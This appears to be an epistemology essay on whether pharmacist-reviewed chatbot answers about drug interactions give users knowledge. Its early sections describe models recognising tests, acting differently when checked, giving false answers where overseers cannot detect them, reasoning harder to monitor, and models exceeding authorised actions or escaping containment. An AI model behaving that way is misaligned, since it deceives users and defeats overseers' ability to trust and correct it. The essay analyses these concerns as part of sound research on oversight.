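A system can behave differently under review only if it can tell when people are testing or checking it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

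This result only partly supports the third step of the selection argument. It comes from one experimental run, and recognising a test is easier than judging whether a pharmacist could assess a particular answer. A model might also recognise a test and answer as it would have otherwise. Still, the more often a model recognises tests, the less its good test results show about how it behaves elsewhere.

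Signs like the fan's are also becoming harder to find. Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs that an answer serves some purpose other than accuracy. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This does not mean that Astra deceives anyone. But if overseers can learn less from a model's reasoning, they have to rely more on checking its answers, and the selection argument concerns the answers they cannot check.

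Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Those tests concerned the model's conduct, so they are weak evidence about whether it would give users false answers. Oversight did work as intended here, since OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. But the tests could reveal only misconduct that occurred during testing and that the testers recognised.

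None of this shows that any current system selectively gives users false answers. Pritchard thinks AI errors do not look like deceit, because AI systems usually back down when challenged. He admits that a system could be trying to deceive and doing it badly, but finds this much less plausible. He adds that real deceit seems to require a sophisticated psychology that generative AI appears to lack, and that researchers who attribute "deception" to AI often use the word without implying intent.

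The selection argument does not require intent, so the point about psychology does not affect it. Training could produce a system that gives false answers mainly where reviewers cannot recognise them, because reviewers penalise only the false answers they recognise. Its measured error rate would then be lower than its true error rate, whether or not the system had motives.

Pritchard's observation about challenged errors is stronger, because it describes how many AI errors look. Guesswork on poorly documented subjects explains these errors at least as well as strategy does. But the observation is subject to the same selection effect as the reviewers' error rates, because users challenge only the false statements they notice. If a system also gave false answers that nobody could recognise, users wouldn't challenge them and the system wouldn't withdraw them. A system that adjusted to the risk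 of getting caught might also withdraw a false answer as soon as someone objected, because the answer had already failed to deceive them.

This reply shows only that Pritchard's evidence cannot rule out strategic falsehoods. An honest system would leave the same record, so the absence of such falsehoods from the record is not evidence that they exist. Testing for them requires questions that overseers can check but that seem uncheckable to the system. If such tests found no extra falsehoods, overseers would have some reason to apply their measured error rates beyond the answers they have checked.

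## Must the user know that the oversight works?

Overseers who ran such tests would have evidence about whether to trust the system's answers. Marta would not have that evidence unless someone told her. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether this matters, and the disagreement is easiest to see by comparing Marta with two other users.

Suppose three people ask the same system whether they can take simvastatin with clarithromycin. Each time, a pharmacist checks the system's warning against an accurate list of drug interactions before releasing it.

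- Ana has read an outside laboratory's report on how well the review works. She would stop relying on the system if the review ended.
- Marta has never wondered whether anyone reviews the answers. If a notice on the screen told her that nobody did, she would stop believing what the system said about drugs.
- Viktor believes whatever a chatbot tells him. He would have believed the warning without any review, and he would ignore the notice.

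For an internalist, Ana's belief has the most support, because the laboratory's report is part of her evidence. Marta and Viktor have only a fluent answer and their general experience of chatbots. If justification depends only on how well a belief fits the evidence, Marta and Viktor are equally justified, even though Viktor would handle new evidence badly. An internalist who also requires a belief to be based on evidence could fault Viktor, since evidence seems to play no part in what he believes.

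A simple reliabilist treats all three alike, because 99.5 per cent of the released answers to easy questions are true, whoever reads them. All three also meet the sensitivity condition, since the pharmacist would have stopped a false warning to any of them.

Safety can distinguish Ana and Marta from Viktor if the answers they receive could easily have gone unreviewed. Suppose the software that sends answers to the pharmacists breaks down several times a month, and the system then answers without review. If a notice appears each time, Ana and Marta would not believe the unreviewed answers, but Viktor would. Without a notice, all three would believe them.

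| | Ana | Marta | Viktor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has evidence that the review works | Yes | No | No |
| Share of released easy answers that are true | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Belief is safe if the review could not easily have been missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief is safe if the review often breaks down and a notice appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belief is safe if the review often breaks down without a notice | No | No | No |

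Ana's knowledge of the review therefore gives her no advantage over Marta in safety, unless it would lead her to discover breakdowns that Marta would miss. A report from last year would not help her discover them, but a page showing whether the review was running today might, if she checked it before relying on an answer.

### Believing a chatbot or believing this chatbot

The table assumes that all three users rely only on the reviewed system. Suppose instead that Viktor divides his easy questions equally among the reviewed chatbot and four unreviewed ones, which give false answers 6.7 per cent of the time. The generality problem then arises again, because the error rate of his method depends on how we describe it. The rate is 0.5 per cent if the method is "believing this reviewed chatbot" and about 5.5 per cent if it is "believing a chatbot".

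Viktor's indifference to which chatbot he uses does not seem enough to justify the broader description, because people are often just as indifferent about clocks. A woman crossing a square looks up at the town hall clock without asking whether anyone maintains it, and would have believed any other clock just as readily. She still seems to learn the time, provided she could not easily have looked at a bad clock instead, as she could in a town full of stopped clocks.

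The same test applies to Viktor. If the reviewed chatbot is the only one on his phone, he could not easily have received an unreviewed answer, so his credulity does not make his belief unsafe. But if he has five similar icons side by side and taps the nearest, he is in much the same position as Henry among the barn facades. Marta would be too if she had the same five icons and no notice showing which answers a pharmacist had checked.

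A risk that has passed need not count against knowledge, as with the guest who had already decided against his disguise. If the company's board kept the review by a single vote last spring but then signed a five-year contract with the pharmacists, the review was secure by the time Viktor asked his question.

### Computational reliabilism

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow all the steps that matter to their results. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) respond to this opacity with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief that results from a reliable computational process is justified even if the believer does not understand the process.

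The theory also describes how someone can tell that a process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list its four sources of evidence:

1. verification and validation, which test whether a program does what its designers specified and whether its results match the facts;
2. robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up when conditions change;
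3. the record of successful and unsuccessful uses; and
4. expert knowledge.

As Schmidt and Blatt point out, this makes the theory a hybrid. The process can justify a belief without anyone knowing that it is reliable, yet the theory also requires people to give reasons for considering it reliable. They think this requirement makes sense if the theory is meant to guide responsible action. On this reading, Marta could know that her drugs interact without being able to defend her reliance on the system. Unlike Ana, she would have no answer if her sister asked why she trusted a chatbot about medicines.

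Schmidt and Blatt accept much of the theory but argue that reliability belongs to the whole process that leads to a person's belief, including how she interprets the result. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who did not know this might conclude that a laboratory contaminated by something else was safe. An officer who knew the map's limits would not, so the same map can be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for the other.

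This is a good objection to treating the three users alike. Suppose the pharmacists check whether two drugs interact but not whether the dose is right. Ana knows this from the laboratory's report. Marta might see a "reviewed" label and assume that a pharmacist had approved the whole answer, including the dose. Knowing what the oversight covers can thus make a user's beliefs more reliable, as well as give her reasons for them.

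Schmidt and Blatt also argue that knowledge requires greater reliability when the moral stakes are higher. They draw on a pair of cases about a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. People are more willing to say he knows this when a mistake would cost him a small fine than when it would be disastrous. If knowledge does depend on the stakes, which philosophers dispute, 99.5 per cent accuracy might be enough for Marta to know that two drugs cause mild drowsiness together, but not that they are safe for her heart.

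Duede (2022) raises a further objection, arguing that the past success of deep learning models, the kind of AI that includes today's chatbots, cannot by itself justify relying on them. A good record from last year may concern a different version of the system or different questions. Durán and Formanek can reply that the record is only one of their four sources of evidence, but a user who has heard only that the system usually does well has little evidence from the other three.

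*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends the theory to people in Marta's position. According to the paper, a third party, such as a patient, is justified in accepting a prediction that a professional made with an AI system's help if and only if the interaction between the professional and the system is reliable. This condition does not depend on what the patient knows, so both Viktor and Ana would be justified under it.

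According to Ferrario and colleagues, one sign of a reliable interaction is a history of complementarity, in which the person and the AI together make fewer errors than either would alone. They treat this only as evidence of reliability, because two poor judges can do better together than alone and still be poor. Complementarity is also difficult to achieve. In a meta-analysis they cite of more than 100 studies, teams of people and AI systems did no better on average than the better of the two working alone.

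A user who knows only that a human reviews the answers doesn't know whether the review helps. The reviewer may add little or even make the results worse. Ana needs to know how well the pharmacists and the system perform together on questions like hers. Ferrario and colleagues would also look for performance tracking after release, audits of recurring errors, and a record of updates that shows users what has changed.

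A pharmacist and the system may also disagree, and the review then works only if the correct judgment prevails. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the suggestion that people should defer to whichever is more reliable. It concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet resolve such disagreements, because most experts are unwilling to say outright that AI systems are better than human specialists.

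### Can accountable overseers fill the gap?

In Koskinen (2023), *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reliability is not enough. The argument concerns scientists, who constantly depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check:

1. Such dependence is acceptable only if scientists can trust their colleagues, because a careless or dishonest colleague could mislead them without their noticing.
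2. Trust of this kind is possible only towards people who can take responsibility for what they do. As Annette Baier put it, trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed.
3. Ordinary instruments fit this picture. A scientist who does not understand a microscope can trust the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.
4. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers.
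5. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for how they work, and scientists who use them depend on something they cannot trust.

Koskinen illustrates the fourth step with a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When they placed it in a scene, image classifiers labeled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works, so nobody could have taken responsibility for this flaw beforehand.

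Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that scientists do not need to trust someone who understands the system. Ortmann's counterexample is AlphaFold2, a version of the protein-structure system. Ortmann argues that scientists need good empirical evidence that it is reliable, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, also rejects the fifth step, arguing that developers can be responsible for a system without understanding how it works.

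These replies seem right about responsibility in general. A doctor can take responsibility for prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands, if good trials support its use. But taking responsibility for the tests does not make someone responsible for each result. If trials show that a drug helps nine patients in ten, the doctor still cannot promise that it will help a particular patient.

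Marta's pharmacist can do more than a tester because she checks the warning itself. She can take responsibility for the warning without knowing how the system produced it, since her evidence comes from the list of interactions. Koskinen similarly accepts that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it separately. The pharmacist's check gives the system's answer the same role as such a hypothesis.

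Other forms of oversight fill less of the gap. An auditor who reads a sample of answers can take responsibility for the error rate she reports, but not for an answer she hasn't read. If one AI system reviews another, both may be opaque, and someone must still take responsibility for the reviewing system. A human reviewer who approves answers because the system seems confident is accountable in that her employer can dismiss her, but she can offer no independent grounds for approving them.

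### Who checks the checkers?

If Marta needs a reason to trust the system, it seems she also needs a reason to trust the pharmacist who checks it. A regulator might inspect the pharmacist, but then Marta needs a reason to trust the regulator. If knowing anything required knowing that each checker was reliable, she would need an endless series of checkers, and neither she nor anyone else who learned it from other people could ever know that her drugs interact.

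John Hardwig's work on epistemic dependence suggests why this requirement is too strong. As Koskinen describes it, Hardwig noticed that no individual scientist has the full justification for a large team's results. Either only the team knows the result, or its members know it even though trust in their colleagues replaces part of their own justification. Hardwig called the trustworthiness of the members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Peer review does not remove the need for trust, because scientists have to trust the reviewers.

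Under the first option, Marta, the pharmacist and the researchers who discovered the interaction would know about it together, but Marta would not know about it on her own. This is a strange thing to say about someone who can use the information to avoid muscle damage. The second option fits ordinary speech better, but it requires her trust to be well placed.

An externalist can end the series at the pharmacist, who must be reliable whether or not Marta knows it. An internalist must end it with something within Marta's or Ana's own perspective. Ana could, for example, accept the laboratory's report by default, as Burge allows, unless she has reasons to doubt it. She would then have a reason to trust the review without needing a separate reason to trust each person behind it.

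Reasons for doubt do arise, for instance if two laboratories disagree about whether the review works. Alvin Goldman discussed this kind of problem in a 2001 paper, "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?". He identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree with each one;
- what other experts think of them, including their credentials;
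- their interests and biases; and
- their track records.

Ana may not understand the laboratories' statistics, but she can notice whether one laboratory answers the other's objections. Agreement among sources is harder to interpret. Goldman pointed out that followers who repeat whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion. Likewise, ten websites that copy one laboratory's press release provide no more evidence than the press release itself.

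The company's statement that its review works is also weak evidence, because the company wants people to use the system. If Ana needs evidence that the chatbot's answers are reliable, its answer that pharmacists check them can hardly provide that evidence, unless she has independent grounds for trusting its answers about itself.

Track records seem more promising, since novices can sometimes verify an expert's predictions. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse, which only an astronomer can predict but anyone can see. Drug warnings are harder to verify. If Marta heeds the warning and has no muscle damage, the outcome would have been the same had the warning been false. She therefore learns almost nothing from her own experience about how accurate the warnings are, and she needs someone else to keep the record.

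### What evidence does the public have?

Schmidt and Blatt propose certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and remain under scrutiny from other experts. Most users could then rely on a certificate without assessing individual experts. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, a document listing a system's main parts, the problems its developers expect and the steps taken to prevent them. It would also have to examine how people use the system, because a good system can still mislead a badly trained user.

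Certifiers make it easier to find out when trust is misplaced, though they do not end the regress. Schmidt and Blatt limit their confidence in certifiers mostly to liberal democracies, where free speech lets people expose a certifier's misconduct. Marchal and colleagues similarly want the public to help decide how much factual error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. They also suggest public logs of significant model updates and of false outputs that developers have withdrawn. Ana could use such a log as a track record, since she cannot compile one herself.

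How much an audit helps the user depends on what the auditor measures. He could correctly report that pharmacists read every answer even if they missed most of the mistakes. To learn how often released answers are false, he has to check a random sample of them against independent evidence. If he checks *n* answers and finds no false ones, he can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below roughly 3/*n*. With 50 answers, he can conclude only that the share is probably below 6 per cent. To show that it is probably below 0.5 per cent, he would need about 600 error-free answers, and about 600 for each kind of question he wanted to certify separately.

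Recent proposals for outside scrutiny of AI companies should meet the same test. Audits under Illinois's SB 315 would give Ana evidence about drug answers only if they measured the accuracy of those answers and she could read the results. Knowing that a company complied with its safety procedures would not tell her how accurate its drug answers are.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar limitation. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An external auditor could help the public, but a company's signature is evidence of a promise, not of what an auditor has found.

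Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Amodei's commitment was part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and evaluators with that task may spend little time checking whether chatbots are right about antibiotics. If they also measured factual accuracy and could publish bad results without the company's permission, they would give Ana much better evidence than the company's own assurances.

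### When does a failure of oversight count against an answer?

People who follow the news about oversight also learn about its failures. A report of a failure can be a defeater by giving Ana a reason to distrust the source of the warning about her two drugs, even if it does not suggest that the drugs are safe together.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that even a very rare error can lead people to stop regarding a program as reliable if the error is serious enough. For example, this could happen if a face-recognition program with an excellent record identified an innocent person as a criminal, even though one mistake would barely change its success rate.

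*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that the right response to an error depends on why it happened. A random fault that does not recur when someone runs the program again may have been bad luck. If the program fails only under certain conditions, such as when people wear masks, users should suspend their trust under those conditions and keep it elsewhere. If users trusted the program because of a test that turns out to be poor, they should replace the test and reconsider the beliefs they based on it.

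It may also be that nobody tested for the problem. Durán describes how NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Doctors and other experts can find such gaps by examining the system, and may also find that it remains reliable for other patients. Examining it seems better than abandoning it after one grave error, though this depends on someone finding out how far the problem extends.

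Most of the failures OpenAI disclosed in 2026 concerned what its systems did rather than what they told users. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the company had failed to contain its agents, but it was not evidence that pharmacists were approving false drug warnings. The problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned the model's conduct.

The news could still matter indirectly if one careless management ran both kinds of oversight. Suppose Ana is 90 per cent confident that the drug review works, and let *r* be how many times more likely the news would be if the review did not work. Her confidence after hearing the news should be

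0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*r*).

If failures to contain agents have little to do with drug review, *r* might be 1.2, and her confidence falls only to 88 per cent. If the same people handle both, *r* might be 5, and her confidence falls to 64 per cent. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of easy answers are false when the review works and 6.7 per cent when it does not. The chance of error she should expect then rises from 1.1 per cent to 1.2 per cent in the first case and 2.7 per cent in the second. Even the larger increase may not defeat her belief about a well-documented interaction, but it could matter for a question the system often gets wrong.

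A failure of the review itself would matter much more. The study in which doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts received less attention than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is better evidence about whether medical reviewers catch mistakes. If Ana read it, she would have to ask whether her pharmacists work from a reliable list or, like those doctors, from their own judgment. She might find the answer in the laboratory's report.

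Ana's interest in oversight therefore exposes her to defeaters that Marta never encounters. If Ana read a false report that the pharmacists had stopped checking answers, she might lose knowledge that Marta kept, even though Ana had taken more care. Some philosophers would say that a defeater can also count against a person who ought to have known about it, but Marta seems to have no duty to follow the trade press. If Viktor read the same report and went on believing the system, a simple reliabilist would have to say that he knows, because the pharmacists would still be stopping the false warnings. Most reliabilists avoid this result by adding that a person loses her justification if she ignores good evidence against her source, even when that evidence is misleading.

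## If the answer is true, does it matter whether the user knows it?

Marta, Ana and Viktor all receive the same true warning, so each can avoid taking simvastatin with clarithromycin, regardless of which of them counts as knowing that the combination is dangerous. In Plato's *Meno*, a correct opinion about the road to Larissa is enough to get a traveller there, and Meno asks why anyone should prize knowledge more. If there is no good reply, a company only needs to make sure that its users act on true answers, whether or not they know that the answers are true.

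### When a second chatbot disagrees

Socrates replied that knowledge is stable, while true opinions run away. Millar (2011) argues that he should have said only that they might run away, because a mere true belief can also last. A belief also doesn't have to last long to be useful. Edward Craig gives the example of someone who wants to know the time now and doesn't care whether she will still know tomorrow what time it was. Marta needs her belief only until she finishes the antibiotic.

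Both objections assume that Socrates meant how long a belief lasts. On the usual reading, Meno asks why knowing something at a given time is better than truly believing it at that time, and Socrates answers that knowledge lasts longer, which fits the question rather badly. Ebrey, in *The Meno*, cites an alternative by Joseph Bjelde, who argues that the usual reading gets both the question and the answer wrong. Drawing on the rest of the dialogue and on Plato's other remarks about stability, Bjelde takes Meno to be asking something harder and denies that the statues of Daedalus simply illustrate the reply. His reading is compatible with the translation that Haslanger set, in which tied opinions first "become knowledge, and then they remain in place". Staying in place may therefore be a result of knowledge and not its whole value.

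Stability could also mean holding up under challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a traveller whose road seems at first to lead the wrong way. If he knows it is the road to Larissa, he is less likely to lose confidence and turn back than if he merely has a true belief. Timothy Williamson similarly claims that a person whose mind is in good order is more likely to still believe something tomorrow if she knows it today than if she merely has a true belief. She might give up a mere true belief because she discovers that it rests on a false assumption, or because misleading evidence is common around her.

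A second chatbot can easily supply misleading evidence. Suppose Marta and Ana both ask an unreviewed one, and it tells them that the drugs are safe together. Ana has read the laboratory's report, so she can compare the two sources. On the earlier figures for easy questions, the reviewed system is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time and the unreviewed one 6.7 per cent. If their errors are independent, the odds that the reviewed system is the one that is right are

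(0.995 × 0.067) / (0.005 × 0.933) ≈ 14 to 1.

Ana should therefore still be about 93 per cent confident in the warning. Marta sees two equally fluent answers. Because she has never heard of the pharmacist's work, she has no reason to prefer either, and she may well drop her true belief.

Oversight that Marta cannot see would help her only if she asked the first system whether it was sure. It may back down, as AI systems often do when a user objects, but a pharmacist who also reads the second reply would stop a false retraction. The review protects Marta's belief against the system she is using, but not against any other source. An externalist who says that she knew about the interaction must accept that her knowledge was easy to lose, while someone who sides with Socrates may conclude that she never had it. If stability is what matters, overseers must not only catch errors but also let Marta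 see which of two conflicting answers somebody has checked.

### What does a reliable origin add?

Stability makes no difference to Marta if she never meets a contrary answer. A harder problem is that if a reliable process is valuable only because it tends to produce true beliefs, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. Linda Zagzebski points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth swamps the value of the reliable process. On this argument, the pharmacist's check adds no value to a true warning.

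J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis suspect that the argument proves too much. If a means to truth adds nothing once a belief is true, then by the same reasoning it adds nothing once a belief is false, so good grounds would never make any belief better. Other critics argue that origins can matter in themselves. People value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact replica, and some philosophers think knowledge similarly has extra value because it is the knower's achievement. This reply hardly applies to Marta, since most of the credit for her true belief belongs to other people.

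Erik Olsson's reply is more useful to her. Olsson argues in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge* (2007) that the swamping argument fails, and in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) he defends a solution that he and Alvin Goldman proposed. They hold that a true belief from a reliable source is worth more because the person is more likely to get further true beliefs, typically by using the same source again. Marta's warning is equally true with or without review, but if she asks 20 more easy questions and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are true is about 90 per cent with review and 25 per cent without it.

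However, this benefit depends on Marta using the system again. If she deletes it after one answer, most of the extra value disappears, although deleting it hardly affects whether she knows about her drugs. Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, goes further and denies that knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it. He thinks people who disagree have confused expected value with value. On his view, a reviewed system is the better choice before Marta reads an answer, but once she has a true answer, it is worth the same whichever system it came from.

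One might reply that avoiding a risk of error is better than running it and escaping. A passenger who gets home safely and then learns that the driver was drunk has reason to be angry, and Marta could likewise complain about a company that gave her unchecked drug advice that happened to be true. Dutant's distinction can probably explain her complaint, since the complaint is about how likely a bad outcome was. Even so, overseers owe Marta a low risk at the time she asks her question, which is another reason why a later audit is not enough.

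### Permission to act, to tell others and to stop asking

Knowledge might also matter because of what it permits people to do. In *The Value and Normative Role of Knowledge*, Dutant discusses the principles that people ought to act only on what they know and believe only what they know. He traces both to Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism. Williamson defends a similar rule, that people ought to assert only what they know, and some philosophers hold that a person may close an inquiry only when she knows the answer.

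If Marta has a true belief but not knowledge, these principles allow her to tell her sister that a chatbot warned her about the two drugs, but not that they are dangerous together. She should also keep looking for the answer. The rule for action is less strict than it sounds, because she can act on other things she knows. She knows that the system warned her and that calling her doctor is easy, which is enough reason to call before taking both drugs. But if the system had told her the drugs were safe together, she would have to rely on that claim itself to take them.

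Dutant doubts that such principles make knowledge good, because a condition for being allowed to do something need not be good in itself. For instance, a hospital may allow a patient morphine only if she is in severe pain, but that does not make the pain good. He also doubts that the goodness of knowledge can explain the principles. Suppose Marta knows about her antibiotic but has merely guessed, correctly, that she should avoid grapefruit juice. She has the same amount of knowledge whichever belief she acts on, so the goodness of knowledge cannot explain why she should act on only one of them.

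He suggests instead that knowledge matters because of its place in these principles, and that it need not be good at all. He admits that this requires a third kind of "ought", besides the usual ones about what is in fact best and what is best as far as the person can tell. If he is right, overseers have to tell Marta which answers she may treat as known before she acts, because otherwise she cannot follow a rule about acting on what she knows. She needs this most when the answer is an assurance.

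### A safe belief or a safe believer?

Marta cares whether the drugs interact, whether her belief about them is true, and perhaps whether it is reasonable. If her belief is both true and reasonable, sceptics can ask, why should she care whether she knows? Dutant credits this question to Mark Kaplan. Ordinary speech sometimes ignores the difference between true belief and knowledge, as when a teacher asks how many students know the capital of Austria.

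Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, directs this doubt at the safety condition. A man wakes on his wedding day, looks at his watch and sees that it is ten to nine. The wedding starts at nine. He badly wants to know the time and shouts to a passer-by to make sure. But he does not want his belief to be true. Nor does he want it to be true in close possibilities, such as one in which he put on black socks instead of grey. Piller's argument runs as follows:

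1. To want the truth is to want one's beliefs to fit the world, as a buyer wants shoes that fit her feet. It is not to want the world to fit one's beliefs.
2. The safety condition starts from a particular belief and asks whether the world would still fit it in close possibilities.
3. Wanting a belief to be safe is therefore not a way of wanting the truth.
4. What people want is to be safe from error themselves, so that they would get the facts right whatever the facts were.

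Sosa's answer to the third step is that a person can want to believe something only if it is true, without wanting it to be true. The groom can hope that his watch is not misleading him and also hope that it is earlier than he thinks. Piller objects that Sosa still defines safety for one particular belief. But a safety theorist who counts every belief that a person could easily have formed in the same way, as seems necessary in Marta's case, is already close to Piller's view.

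The fourth step has better support. Piller imagines a brother who recognises an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes he has been insulted, he is right and his belief is safe, but he misses every subtler insult. A drug system could have the same fault. Suppose patients ask about 100 pairs of drugs, 20 of which are dangerous. The system warns them about the five worst pairs and calls the other 95 harmless. Its warnings are always true, and a patient who receives one has a safe belief. But 15 of its 95 assurances are false, so its users are not safe from error.

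On Piller's view, overseers should protect users across the whole range of questions they are likely to ask, and a company could not show that it did so by proving that all its warnings were true. How much protection users need depends on how much mistakes would harm them. Builders, for example, wear helmets but not armour that would withstand any impact. Users are still protected if the protection came about by luck, just as a lottery winner is safe from poverty.

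Piller also disputes Pritchard's verdict on Temp, whose hidden helper heats the room to match the reading on a broken thermometer. Temp could learn the temperature from this arrangement if he knew that it works like a thermostat, but he misunderstands his source. Marta may also misunderstand hers if she thinks the AI system alone makes the answers accurate. A line on the screen about the pharmacists would correct that misunderstanding.

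### Would a probability be enough?

Some traditions in epistemology, as Dutant mentions, do without knowledge and work with probabilities. On this approach, Marta needs a figure that is well calibrated, which means that about 90 per cent of the answers marked "90 per cent likely" are true, and so on for other figures. Let *p* be the probability that two drugs are dangerous together, *d* the harm if they are and she takes both, and *c* the cost of avoiding the combination. She should avoid it if

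*pd* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*d*.

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of taking precautions, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify them. She should then heed a warning even from a mediocre system, but rely on an assurance only if it is at least 99 per cent likely to be true. If the earlier error rates also hold for assurances, a reviewed answer to an easy question meets that threshold, at 99.5 per cent. An unreviewed one does not, at 93.3 per cent, nor does a reviewed answer to a hard question, at 78 per cent. She can decide what to do without settling whether she knows the answer is true, just as the owner of a lottery ticket can plan her spending without knowing that the ticket will lose.

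This is probably the strongest case against making knowledge the aim, at least for a single decision such as Marta's. But calibration can be less informative than it sounds. In the example of 1,000 questions, the unreviewed system could mark every answer "90 per cent likely" and be perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the answers are true. The figure would still be too low for the easy questions and much too high for the hard ones, of which the system gets only 60 per cent right. Overseers would have to measure accuracy on narrow groups of questions and show users the results, though they might not need to withhold any answers. To decide what to do, Marta would also need to know how bad muscle damage is, and she would have to take someone's word for that too.

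### What nobody can understand for her

Jonathan Kvanvig concludes from the debate about value that epistemologists should study understanding instead of knowledge. Understanding a subject, for Kvanvig, requires grasping how one's beliefs about it fit together. Marta may know that she should not combine her two drugs, but she cannot work out whether a different antibiotic would cause the same problem. Carter and Pritchard describe a similar gap in practical skill. An expert guitarist can tell an amateur exactly how to play a difficult riff. The amateur may then know that this is the way to play it but still be unable to play it.

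Marta has to understand an answer herself, even if a pharmacist can check it for her. Plato's Socrates might have thought it worse for her not to understand the answer than not to check it, since Ebrey reads him as finding Meno too deferential to other people's wisdom.

Kvanvig thinks a person can come to understand something through the kinds of luck that rule out knowledge. If so, Marta could understand the interaction from the one accurate page she happened to open among forty false ones. Pritchard accepts this for fake-barn luck but not for stopped-clock luck, and other philosophers reject it for both. Berit Brogaard questions whether understanding is a separate good from knowledge, because knowing a whole subject also requires that a person's beliefs about it fit together.

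Overseers who wanted users to understand would have to judge explanations as well as verdicts, and they might have to let some falsehoods through. Catherine Elgin's example is the ideal gas law, which has helped scientists understand how gases behave even though no actual gas obeys it. An AI system might tell Marta that her two drugs compete for the same enzyme. A strict reviewer would delete that sentence because clarithromycin actually disables the enzyme, but the sentence could help her see why another antibiotic might be harmless. To find out whether she had understood, someone would have to ask her about a new case, such as a statin that the body breaks down differently.

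Marta loses little by leaving the understanding to others for a single course of antibiotics, as long as she can reach one of them when her prescription changes. A patient who takes six medicines for years loses more, because she will keep encountering combinations she has not thought to ask about.
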